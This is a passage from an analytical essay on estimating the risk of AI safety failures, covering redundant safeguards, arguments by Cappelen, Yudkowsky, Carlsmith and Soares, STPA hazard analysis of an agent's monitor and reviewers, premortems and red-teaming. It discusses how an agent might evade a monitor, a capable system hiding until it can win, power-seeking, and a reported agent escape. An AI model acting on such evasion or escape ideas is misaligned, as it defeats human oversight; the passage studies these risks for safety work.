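One of Rasmussen's examples was the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a British car ferry that left Zeebrugge in Belgium on 6 March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes, and 193 people died. The sailor whose job was to close the doors was asleep in his cabin. The officer who should have made sure he closed them had gone up to the bridge, where company instructions also required him to be before the ship sailed. The captain couldn't see the doors from there, and assumed they were shut because no one had reported otherwise. Captains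 in the fleet had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers had not taken the request seriously.

An analyst who calculated the risk from the written procedures would have counted a sailor, an officer and a captain as three separate checks. In practice, all three depended on the sailor being awake. Using Rasmussen's theory, the analyst could have predicted that the checks would weaken, but not which would weaken first or how long it would take.

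### When extra protection makes a system less safe

Some managers respond to weak safeguards by adding more. Scott Sagan warned against relying on this approach in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), which he wrote when American nuclear plants were under pressure to hire more guards after the 11 September 2001 attacks.

Backups can share a weakness, which limits what they add. Sagan was also concerned with extra parts that introduce new dangers. Suppose each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working for terrorists, and one traitor is enough to let them in. The chance of at least one traitor is about 1% with ten guards and nearly 10% with 100. More guards also make an attack from outside harder, so the best number depends on which threat is greater. The company faces a similar problem if it monitors its first AI model with a second one that has access to all its confidential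 data.

People also rely on one another's checks. In a famous experiment from 1968, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who thought that they were the only witness, 85% reported it before the seizure ended. Of those who thought that four others could hear it too, only 31% did. If five real witnesses each had a 31% chance of getting help, independently of one another, the chance that at least one would do so is

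1 − 0.69⁵ ≈ 84%

so the victim would be no better off with five witnesses than with one.

The same could happen if the company hired a second reviewer. A reviewer who works alone misses 5% of dangerous actions. Two equally careful reviewers would both miss only 0.25%, if their mistakes were independent. But if each relaxes because of the other and misses 20%, both miss 4%, which is hardly better than one careful reviewer. If each misses more than about 22%, the pair does worse than the single reviewer did. The company can partly avoid this by keeping each reviewer from knowing which actions the other will see.

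Sagan's remaining worry was that people take greater risks when they feel protected, as NASA's managers did when they relied on the second O-ring. The size of this effect varies a great deal. In a trial in Munich, taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively and had about as many accidents as those without. But the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found in 2003 that American seat-belt laws saved lives, with no clear sign that drivers had become more careless.

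For AI agents, the additional risk could be large because giving an agent more to do is so easy. A monitor that stops 95% of harmful actions reduces harm to a twentieth of its previous level if everything else stays the same. But if the company trusts the monitor enough to let the agent attempt twenty times as many dangerous tasks, harm returns to that previous level. The monitor may still be worthwhile, since the company now gets much more work done.

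### Could safeguards make the eventual failure worse?

If safeguards encourage developers to build more powerful systems, they might prevent a small disaster now and lead to a larger one later. The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Safety*, turn this worry into an argument against many AI safety measures. They offer it partly as a puzzle, because the reasoning looks sound but hardly anybody would accept the conclusion.

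They begin with a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks for chalk, which would improve her grip and let her climb higher, but wouldn't prevent the fall. It would be wrong to give it to her, because a fall from four feet may break a few bones, while one from higher up may kill her. The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. (By a failure they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.)
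2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be for the world.
3. We should expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we add safety measures than if we don't.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

It follows that we shouldn't add the safety measures, but the argument doesn't apply to every precaution. For example, sterilising surgical instruments doesn't make them more dangerous over time, so the second and third premises don't hold in that case.

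A small calculation shows how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a failure this year would do one unit of damage, and this amount grows by 10% a year as AI becomes more powerful. If the chance of a first failure without safeguards is 20% each year, that failure does about 1.7 units of damage on average. Safeguards that halve the yearly chance raise the average damage to 10 units, because the failure tends to come much later.

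But this assumes that the danger never ends. If it ends after 20 years, the expected damage is about 1.5 units without safeguards and 1.8 with these mediocre ones. Better safeguards, which cut the yearly chance of failure to 2%, reduce the expected damage to 0.9 units, because there is then a two-thirds chance that no failure happens in those 20 years.

Some optimists reject the first premise. They have to believe that safety will improve faster than danger grows, because safeguards that only make disasters rarer just postpone the first one. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that it will. Every safeguard depends somewhere on people or devices of limited reliability, a problem they call bottlenecking. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, which doing damage does not. And even if AI strengthens protection as fast as it increases the danger, the balance between them will fluctuate,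 so the danger will sometimes be ahead.

Dung and Mai accept the point about bottlenecks but treat it as a reason to use several safeguards together. A limit on reliability also makes failure certain only if the danger never ends. Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable was weak for the same reason.

Others reject the second premise because people can limit the damage when AI fails, as a net would for the climber. Cappelen and colleagues reply that such measures depend on the same fallible people and devices, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. They add that the measures could make the time of failure more uncertain, which is bad if damage rises steeply with time. If damage equals the square of the years until failure, for example, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage, while an even chance of failure in year 5 or year 15 does 125 on average. But they concede that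 handles fixed to the cliff might be an excellent idea, because they would help the climber up and let her slow her fall.

Other objections concern the focus on the first failure. Perhaps people learn from it, or the benefits of AI outweigh the harm. In the best of these objections, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If we can save only the village, we should, even though that makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly. Cappelen and colleagues list this as an objection to the third premise, but it undermines the second, since a worse first failure doesn't have to mean a worse world. They answer that we can't be sure the later disasters will come, and that destroying the village might lead the town to protect itself. They also admit that the overall effect is complicated in such cases, and so retreat considerably from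 their original conclusion.

The third premise may hold for some safety measures and fail for others. In its favour, *Automation and Its Discontents*, by Sterri and Skjelbred, notes that training on human feedback, a safety technique, has arguably been crucial to making AI models reliable enough to sell. But a commenter in the online discussion *AI safety a climb to Armageddon* observes that developers seem to be rushing ahead even without promising safety methods. If they would build the same systems anyway, withholding safeguards wouldn't make AI less powerful when it fails. Another commenter points out that many people who worry about AI want to pause its development. A pause is also a safety measure, one that would be like persuading the climber to come down.

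*AI Survival Stories*, a later paper by Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, gives accidents a more positive role. One way humanity might survive is by banning the development of more powerful AI, and the philosophers suggest using accidents to win support for a ban. Preventing small accidents could then remove the warnings that would have persuaded people.

Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm more likely for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also think the plan might not work. Companies could present a small accident as a fixable technical fault, while a very large accident might come too late for a ban to help, and the most dangerous systems might give no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would also struggle to make a convincing case afterwards.

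Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they never proposed causing accidents, only working hard for a ban after one. They also deny that their plan allows accidents in the morally relevant sense, even if it makes them more likely. This answers part of the ethical objection, but the practical objection is harder to answer because nobody can ensure that the first accident is large enough to alarm governments and small enough to recover from.

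## Whether unpredictable failure modes make failure more likely

How likely a system is to fail is a separate question from how predictable its failure mode is. If a system has a 1% chance of failing, spread evenly over 1,000 failure modes, it will probably work, though nobody could guess how it would fail if it did. A system with a 50% chance of failing because of one worn cable is far more dangerous, even though its failure mode is obvious. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne took it as a premise that a safety failure will certainly occur. People sometimes support such a premise by pointing out that nobody can list all the ways AI safeguards might fail, but that doesn't show that failure is even probable.

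Counting failure modes doesn't help much in judging how likely failure is, either. In the *Fault Tree Handbook*'s example with two amplifiers, 28 of the modes together made up only 5% of the failures. An analyst could split each of those modes in two, making 56, without changing the probability of failure. So even if failure modes are hard to predict, it takes some further argument to show that failure is more likely.

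### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky gives one such argument in *Belief in Intelligence*. He can't predict which moves Garry Kasparov, the former world chess champion, will make against a lesser grandmaster, but he can predict that Kasparov will win. Similarly, a visitor whose friend is driving him to the airport may not know which way the friend will turn at any junction, but can still be sure they will reach the airport.

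The same reasoning applies if a very capable AI system is in Kasparov's position and the people guarding it are in Mr. G's. We couldn't predict how the system would get past the safeguards, but we should expect it to get past them all. On this view, a sceptic who won't believe in the danger until he hears the exact failure mode is like someone who won't bet on Kasparov until he has seen the moves.

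This is a fair answer to the sceptic, because being unable to name a failure mode is not evidence of safety, but it isn't evidence of danger either. Yudkowsky can't predict either grandmaster's moves, and he admits that he would make the same guess about the next move whichever of them was playing, yet only one is likely to win. He is confident that Kasparov will win because he knows that Kasparov wants to win and is the better player. In the airport example, he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city.

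The first difficulty in applying this argument to AI is that we may not know the system's goals. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that training could give a very capable AI system strange goals that nobody intended. If so, we don't know its goals in the way we know Kasparov's, and the argument has to rely on a prediction that holds for most goals, just as a passenger who didn't know the driver's destination could still predict that he would stop for petrol when the tank ran low. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) states the usual candidate, which is that capable systems that plan strategically will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps with most objectives. This may well be true, but it is a substantial claim about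 AI systems and needs its own evidence.

Skill is the other thing that supplies confidence in chess, and players can measure it. In the Elo rating system, a player rated d points below the opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. The ratings come from the results of many games. They also assume that both sides start with the same pieces, and the blogger titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, tested what happens when they don't. He is an amateur with a rating of about 1,100, while the chess program Stockfish has one of about 3,549, so the formula gives him roughly one chance in 1.3 million. When he removed Stockfish's queen before the start, he won nine games out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish lost about half the time. Without one rook it was still formidable, and he needed about 50 games to beat it once.

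*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* makes a similar point about AlphaZero, another chess program far stronger than any human. A grandmaster should reliably beat it if it starts without its queen. Even with equal pieces, AlphaZero lost 24 of 1,200 games to Stockfish, which it normally outplayed.

Unlike chess, a war between people and a rogue AI system would involve things like secret information, new technology and betrayal, which titotal thinks mostly favour the more intelligent side. But people could begin with an advantage much larger than an extra queen, since they control the armies and the electricity. Commenters replied that a clever system would stay hidden until it was sure to win. In that case, people's advantage would count only if somebody discovered the system early, and the dispute is about whether the safeguards can do that.

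The reply is weaker against limits that apply from the beginning. If the company's agent can only read one table and fill in one form, it is handicapped from the start, like a chess player missing most of their pieces, whether or not anybody suspects it. But while titotal could find out how much difference a rook made by playing 50 games, nobody has a comparable record for AI systems much more capable than today's, so nobody knows how large a handicap would be enough.

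### Space probes, reactors and computer security

In *A Cursed Problem*, the tenth chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares make another argument, which doesn't depend on chess. They compare getting useful work safely out of an artificial superintelligence with three notoriously difficult kinds of engineering. Kraus (2025) summarises the comparisons in a review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Defects in a space probe often appear only after launch, when it is too late to repair them. A nuclear reaction can feed on itself faster than operators can respond, and the margin for error may be narrow. Computer security has to hold against every odd case an intelligent attacker might find, and with a superintelligence the attacker could be the system itself. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem is far beyond humanity's present knowledge and skill.

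These comparisons are better grounds for pessimism than ignorance alone, because each gives a reason why failure should be more likely. If nobody can reach a system to repair it, a small flaw is more likely to be fatal. If trouble spreads quickly, people have less time to stop it, and if something is searching for gaps, it will find rare ones. But the comparisons don't establish how likely failure is. Many space probes have worked, and most reactors have run for decades without a meltdown. In *An Argument that Cybersecurity Is Basically Okay*, the security expert Bruce Schneier quotes the view that the world has got by with makeshift computer security and avoided the giant digital catastrophes people predicted. He accepts that this is true so far, but worries that it will change as computers become able to act in the physical world.

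Kraus objects that such comparisons can mislead when a technology has no clear precedent. In their online material, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways in which superintelligence would be harder to handle than nuclear weapons, which can't copy or improve themselves. Kraus answers that nuclear weapons were developed from lethal explosives, whereas the precursors of superintelligence so far are mostly harmless chat assistants. That answer was easier to defend in December 2025 than after OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026. It is also another comparison, and exchanging comparisons doesn't seem to help anyone estimate the probability of failure.

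Kraus's objection about learning is stronger. Yudkowsky and Soares think that lessons from AI systems weak enough to test safely may not carry over to the first system that could kill everyone, much as tests on Earth may not show whether a probe will survive near Mars. He points out that they don't explain why the two kinds of system should differ so sharply. If capabilities grow gradually, developers could use each generation of systems to make the next one safer.

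Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2026 with *Irretrievability or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, and the discussion that followed cleared up part of the disagreement. His defenders said he had never denied that people can learn from earlier failures. He doubts they will learn enough. One commenter suggested treating "first try" as a matter of degree: the less an attempt resembles all the previous attempts put together, the more it counts as a first try. On this definition, a slightly more capable AI model is hardly a first try, while a model that can do its own weapons research is much closer to one.

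Another commenter noted that having only one try doesn't make failure likely. One of Yudkowsky's examples was the Maginot Line, the fortifications France hoped would stop a German invasion. The French had only one chance to get their defence right and failed, but the Germans also had only one chance to get their attack right, and they succeeded. Whether people can try again affects how bad a failure is and what they can learn from it, but it isn't evidence of how likely the first attempt is to fail.

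### Needing every step, or only one

Some arguments about the likelihood of disaster turn on the number of steps involved. Take five events, each with a probability of 0.6, and assume that they are independent. If a disaster requires all five, its probability is

0.6⁵ ≈ 7.8%

but if any one of them is enough, it is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 99%

So two people who agree on the probability of every event can reach very different probabilities for the outcome, depending on whether they think it requires all of the events (AND) or at least one (OR). Both calculations also assume that the events are independent. If a single cause determines whether all five events happen or none do, both answers are 60%.

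A fault tree contains both kinds of junction, so people can describe the same plan in ways that sound reassuring or alarming. The company can say that harm by the agent requires a dangerous case and three failed safeguards, while a critic can say that any one of eight minimal cut sets is enough to cause it. Both descriptions are correct, and people who start from either one will calculate the same probability of harm if they use the right joint probabilities.

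Intuition doesn't help much here. In a 1974 summary quoted by Farnam Street, a website about decision-making, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote that people overestimate the probability that several things will all happen and underestimate the probability that at least one will. They start from the probability of a single event and adjust too little. For instance, if 100 parts each have an independent 1% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one fails, even though the parts sound quite reliable.

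### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as scientific research, make plans in pursuit of objectives, and understand how they could gain power over people. His argument has six premises, and he gave each a probability conditional on the ones before it. Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, gave his own quick estimates for the same premises.

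| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look worth using | 40% | 90% |
| Some of them seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% |
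| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |
| All six | about 5% | about 69% |

Carlsmith warned readers not to take his figure too seriously. The result ranged from about 1% to about 40% with low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. He also said the product is a lower limit, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false.

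Soares thinks the method itself lowers the answer. Someone who wants to look reasonably uncertain will give each premise a probability of around a half, so the estimate from an argument with n premises tends towards 1 in 2ⁿ. That is about 1.6% for six premises and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies between them. Soares also got a lower estimate of the same risk from six premises (69%) than from a version of the argument with only three (77%).

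But Carlsmith's estimate hardly changed when he reduced the argument to three premises. The shorter version gives 65% × 35% × 20%, or about 4.6%, whereas guessing one half for each premise would have raised the estimate to 12.5%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he wrote the shorter version after the longer one and tried to keep the two consistent.

Yudkowsky calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver in August 2015. Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages, gave him at most a 50% chance of passing each, and concluded that his overall chance was about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put the chance at 75%.

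Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the three mistakes that Yudkowsky thinks people make: they fail to use properly conditional probabilities, overlook other routes to the same result, and prefer middling probabilities at every step. The first is hard to avoid even for people who know about it, because they have to imagine how much their beliefs would have changed by the time the early steps had come true.

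An invented example gives an idea of the size of this effect. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a certain gloomy view of AI is right, in which case each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening. If the view is wrong, each has a 40% chance. Every step then has a 51% chance on its own, and multiplying six of those gives 1.8%. The right answer is

0.2 × 0.95⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 15%

which is more than eight times as high. By the time five of the steps had happened, the gloomy view would almost certainly be right, and the sixth step would have a 92% chance.

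The same mathematics applies to the three safeguards with 5% failure rates, which failed together far more often than 0.0125% of the time. The company that multiplied those three rates committed the multiple-stage fallacy, with each safeguard's failure as a stage. Anyone who accepts the charge of multiple-stage fallacy against Carlsmith should be equally suspicious of safety claims that rest on a long list of safeguards.

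Kaufman defends breaking estimates into steps. Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) works, but Kaufman had used conditional probabilities. Kaufman adds that two bad examples don't show that the method usually fails. Businesses often estimate what share of a website's visitors will buy something by multiplying the shares who complete each step, and this works better than guessing the total. That is a good example, but those businesses can usually count how many visitors complete each step, and nobody can get similar counts for Carlsmith's premises.

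Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims really do require many things to happen, such as the prediction that somebody will win the lottery and shortly afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. In his view, people shouldn't stop multiplying probabilities for fear of a fallacy, but they need skill to divide an argument into its natural parts. He thinks the case for catastrophe has at least two such parts, and probably three. The two are that advanced AI arrives and that it goes fatally wrong.

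Soares also wants survival written as a chain of conditions. For example, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a competent research culture. With his illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith answers that this estimate depends on whether humanity needs all three, and that it surely has some chance without one of them. In other words, the chain overlooks other routes to survival, which is one of the mistakes on Yudkowsky's own list.

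Arguments that need only one of several possible failures to happen can mislead in the opposite direction, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out. Suppose somebody lists ten independent ways the agent's safeguards could fail and gives each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one happens is then 65%, but if the true figure for each is 1%, it is under 10%. People have trouble telling 1% from 10% without data, so a long list of possible failures can make disaster look likely even when it isn't.

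### Bridges, airliners and new rockets

Instead of analysing the steps, one could ask how often similar things fail. Finished bridges rarely fall down, even though almost all the possible ways of arranging steel and concrete across a river would, because engineers don't pick at random. Similarly, even if most possible AI systems, or most possible goals for one, would be dangerous, as some argue, the same may not be true of the systems that developers actually build.

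The reply works for bridges because engineers know how to design one that will stand. Nobody has a design they know will work for AI systems much more capable than people. Engineers learned partly from bridges that fell, and their designs still sometimes failed when they went beyond what they had learned. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State, which was unusually slender for its length, opened in July 1940 and shook apart in a moderate wind four months later.

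A system can have unpredictable failure modes and still be unlikely to fail, and airliners are the clearest example. The two Comets and the Aloha Airlines roof were lost for reasons their designers had not foreseen, and nobody thinks engineers have now found every such cause. Yet Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, very roughly estimates that there are 100,000 commercial flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or about one accident per 10 million flights.

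Downer credits this record to slow changes in design, large fleets of similar aircraft and the lessons of past crashes. Frequent flying exposes rare flaws. At 100,000 flights a day, a flaw that brings down one flight in 10 million will cause three or four crashes a year. Engineers can investigate those crashes, and manufacturers can then correct the flaw across the fleet.

New rockets have few of these advantages. Eight American companies made their first attempt to reach orbit between 2006 and January 2025. Seven failed (SpaceX, Rocket Lab, Virgin Orbit, Astra, Firefly, ABL and Relativity), and only Blue Origin succeeded. Experienced builders have done better, but some of their new rockets have also failed on the first launch. The first Atlas V, Falcon 9 and Vulcan rockets all reached orbit, while the first Ariane 5 and Japan's first H3 did not.

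SpaceX lost its first three rockets and reached orbit with the fourth. Its later Falcon 9 lost only about three of its first 500 missions, counting one whose rocket exploded on the launch pad. The engineers in 2006 couldn't have listed the failure modes they would discover over the next two decades. They didn't need to know them in advance, because they survived each failure and studied the wreckage and data.

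An AI control strategy has some of what Downer describes. Companies can run an agent millions of times, so they gain experience with it much faster than they could with an aircraft. They can also keep a complete record of what it did and correct a fault in every copy at once. But each new model changes the design and makes some of that experience out of date. An agent may also learn to get around a monitor, whereas the air an aircraft flies through doesn't adapt to the aircraft's design.

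The agent is therefore probably closer to an airliner for common mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file, but it is closer to a rocket on its first flight for rare and catastrophic mistakes that only the newest model is capable of. Even for those, seven failures in eight is not a sensible estimate of the risk, because a rocket has to do thousands of things right within a few minutes to reach orbit, whereas an agent that stops working usually does no harm.

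### When ignorance should change the estimate

How much an unknown failure mode should raise the estimated risk of failure depends first on how the risk was estimated. If the company added up the risks on its fault tree, learning that the tree is incomplete should raise the estimate, because missing failure modes can only add to it. If the estimate comes from the record of whole systems, it should stay roughly the same, because the record already includes failures that nobody expected. For example, someone who knows that one new dam in 300 fails doesn't need to raise the estimate to one in 200 after realising that he can't predict how a dam would fail. This holds only if the next system resembles the ones on record.

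The starting estimate matters as well. Doubt about the analysis tends to raise a very low figure, as Ord and colleagues argued, but it should lower a very high one. Kraus mentions that Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of dying because of AI. Suppose that there is a 20% chance that the reasoning behind such a figure is flawed, and that the risk would then be 20%. The combined estimate is

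0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 20% ≈ 84%

which is still appalling, but leaves over thirty times as much room for survival. Somebody who can't foresee how things will go wrong probably can't foresee every way in which they might go right either. Soares seems to agree, since he says that most of his hope comes from some surprise he hasn't thought of.

When a mid-range probability estimate rests on little evidence, not knowing the failure mode is mainly a reason to widen the margins. An analyst who estimates 40% might instead say "somewhere between 10% and 70%" without changing the average. For small risks, wider margins can also raise the average, because people usually think of those margins as multiples. If an analyst estimates a 1% risk, give or take a factor of ten, and considers 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally likely, the average is 3.7%.

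The risk from hidden flaws depends heavily on whether people can survive a failure and learn from it. Suppose a system has ten hidden flaws, each with a 2% chance of causing a failure on each use. The chance of a failure on the first use is 18%. If the owners can repair each flaw after it causes a failure, then after 200 uses they will have found nearly all of them, and the chance of a failure on the next use will have fallen to about 0.35%. But if nobody can survive the first failure, it will almost certainly end the process long before the 200th use.

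This is why Yudkowsky and Kraus can agree that nobody knows the failure modes in advance and still expect such different outcomes. They disagree about whether the failures that people survive will be similar enough to the ones that people wouldn't survive. Evidence on that question would be more useful than another list of ways AI might go wrong.

People can also take failure seriously without thinking it likely. Price's principle is that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A system with a 2% risk of failure will probably work, but at that rate airlines would lose about 2,000 flights a day.

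## Methods for finding failure modes in advance and limiting the rest

Analysts can find some failure modes before they do harm, and a company can limit the damage from the rest. Fault trees trace a loss back to parts that break, so they are least useful when the loss comes from bad interactions between working parts. Leveson's STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), based on her STAMP model of accidents, is meant to find those interactions.

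### STPA on the agent's three safeguards

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages, which an analyst could apply to the company's agent as follows.

1. Losses and hazards. The analyst lists the outcomes the company can't accept, such as a leak of customers' data, and then the states of the system that could lead to them. One such hazard is "an action with large consequences takes effect before anyone has judged it". Turning a hazard around gives a constraint the system has to enforce.
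2. Control structure. The analyst draws everyone and everything that gives commands, along with the feedback each of them gets. The monitor can block the agent and sees its actions. The reviewer can approve an action and sees the monitor's comment. A manager decides on release after reading the test results, and an operations team can stop the agent.
3. Unsafe control actions. For every command, the analyst asks whether it could create a hazard by being absent, by being given in the wrong circumstances, by coming at the wrong time, or by lasting too long or not long enough.
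4. Causal scenarios. The analyst works out why each unsafe control action might happen.

The third stage might produce a table like this one:

| Command | Absent | Given wrongly | Wrong time | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor blocks an action | A harmful action goes ahead | The block interrupts a repair and leaves a server exposed | The block comes after the action has taken effect | The block lapses before anyone investigates |
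| Reviewer approves an action | An urgent security fix waits for hours | A harmful action takes effect | Approval comes before the monitor has finished | Approval of one action also covers later ones |
| Operations team stops the agent | The damage continues | Half-finished changes break a service | The data has already gone | The team restarts the agent before finding the cause |

A reviewer may approve an action before the monitor has finished. An analyst who asks how this could happen might identify the blank comment field as one cause, because it looks the same whether the monitor ran out of time or found nothing wrong. The analyst can find this problem without any part breaking. An easy fix is for the monitor to write "not judged" when it runs out of time.

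Twelve commands produce 48 questions, which a small team can work through. However, the team can only ask about commands and connections that somebody has drawn. STPA would prompt the analyst to ask when a request for approval might be absent, but the analyst would still have to think of scheduled jobs to find the program that the agent schedules for midnight.

### How STPA compares with older methods

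Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA with fault trees and FMEA (failure modes and effects analysis). In FMEA, analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail. They divided 21 students into three groups, which listed safety requirements for the software in train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Each group used a different method on each system.

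| Method | Share of all reported requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

STPA took about a third longer than fault trees and produced nearly twice as many requirements. But the comparison is based on only nine lists, written by students with little experience of safety analysis. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, so they seem to compare the lengths of the lists rather than show how much of a complete list each method found. The total leaves out any requirement that every group missed.

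The advantage was much smaller in Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, a case study of a car system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver doesn't respond. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. After the researchers matched the two lists, there were 30 distinct hazards: 11 found by both methods, 11 only by STPA and 8 only by FMEA. They concluded that the two methods give similar results, although STPA described the causes in more detail.

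The fish-counting method from earlier gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analyses missed. FMEA's list comes to 19 hazards once its finer distinctions are merged to match STPA's. The estimated total is then 22 × 19 / 11 = 38, so both missed about eight. There may well be more, because neither method found any hazards caused by human error. Sulaman and colleagues suggest that the system involves little human input, but it depends on a driver noticing a warning. A company would probably learn more by using both methods than by choosing the better one.

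### STPA on frontier AI

Mylius applied STPA to a published sketch of a safety argument for an AI agent that does research inside its developer's company. He listed 18 hazards and traced four unsafe control actions to their causes. These included technical, human and organisational causes that the sketch had not spelled out, though it was not meant to be exhaustive.

To show that STPA needn't take much staff time, Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked on it part-time for five months. According to Google, doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents by exposing the defects the engineers found. The people who made this judgement already knew about the incidents, though, and hindsight makes causes look easier to find. Mylius recommends trying STPA on a real developer's system and comparing the hazards it finds with those the developer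 already knew about.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, came closer to a real deployment by reconstructing a typical AI company from public documents. They set fault trees aside partly because people might lose control of an AI system gradually, with no single event for a tree to start from. Using STPA, they found that an order to stop an agent could come too late even if everyone made the right decision, because the decision procedure is slow or the warning is waiting in a queue. The public documents mention a 30-minute monitoring delay, during which an agent that acts once a second would take 1,800 actions.

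They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which looks for ways that ordinary variation in people's work can combine to cause an accident. This led them to examine the policies that set the agent's permissions, the monitor's alarm threshold and the rules for human review. If a company gradually relaxes these policies to get more work done, all the safeguards weaken together. The fault tree for the company's agent omits this shared cause and shows the monitor and the reviewer as separate branches. A new model could also suddenly make the monitor's settings out of date.

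Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would have drawn the system differently, and that without operational data nobody can tell which of the hazards they found actually occur. The resonance method also assumes that people and machines are doing their best, so it doesn't cover an agent that works against its safeguards. They sensibly declined to rank the hazards by likelihood, but this means a company can't tell from their list which hazards to address first.

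Language models could reduce the effort such analyses take, and Carlucci and colleagues used them to suggest scenarios. But a model may skew which scenarios people consider. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool for hazard analysis and finds hazards in the tool, such as a report being emailed while errors are still unresolved. If the tool's model resembles the agent's monitor, it may overlook the same things the monitor does.

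### Premortems

A premortem is a way to bring out worries that people have but haven't mentioned. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in a 2007 article, *Performing a Project Premortem*. Before starting work, the team imagines that the project has already failed badly. Everyone spends a few minutes alone writing down why, and then they read out their reasons in turn. A junior engineer who would otherwise hesitate to criticise the plan can do so as part of the exercise.

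Klein wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes. He cited *Back to the Future*, a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington. They asked people to explain events that were either past or future, and either certain or merely possible. People gave more reasons, and more concrete ones, when they took the event as certain. Whether it was in the past or the future made little difference.

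The researchers counted and classified the reasons but did not test whether they were correct, and they did not study teams examining their own plans. The experiment therefore supports telling a team "the plan has failed" instead of "the plan might fail", but it doesn't show that the team will find 30% more of the real failure modes, because the extra reasons could all be wrong.

In 2010 Beth Veinott, Gary Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on students who were assessing a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if people start out overconfident, but the experiment didn't measure whether the problems the students found were real. A premortem takes about an hour, so it is worth doing even on weak evidence, but it can't find failure modes that nobody in the room can imagine.

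### Red-teaming as sampling

In red-teaming, people or programs attack a system to find its weaknesses before somebody else does. It is the most direct way to look for failures that an adversary would search for, but a red team only samples the possible attacks. With 500 independent attempts, a team will almost certainly find a weakness that one attack in 100 exposes, but it has only about a 5% chance of finding one that one attack in 10,000 exposes. After release, a persistent attacker could make many times more attempts than the team did.

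Skilled attackers are better at finding failures than random sampling, but their attempts are less varied than they look. If 500 attempts are all variations on 20 ideas, the effective sample size is closer to 20 than to 500. The attackers may also think of the same ideas as the people who built the safeguards, just as the student programmers made the same mistakes as each other.

Suppose the company thinks there is a 50% chance that its agent has a serious weakness, and that its red team would find such a weakness 60% of the time. After a clean result, the chance that the weakness exists is

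(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%

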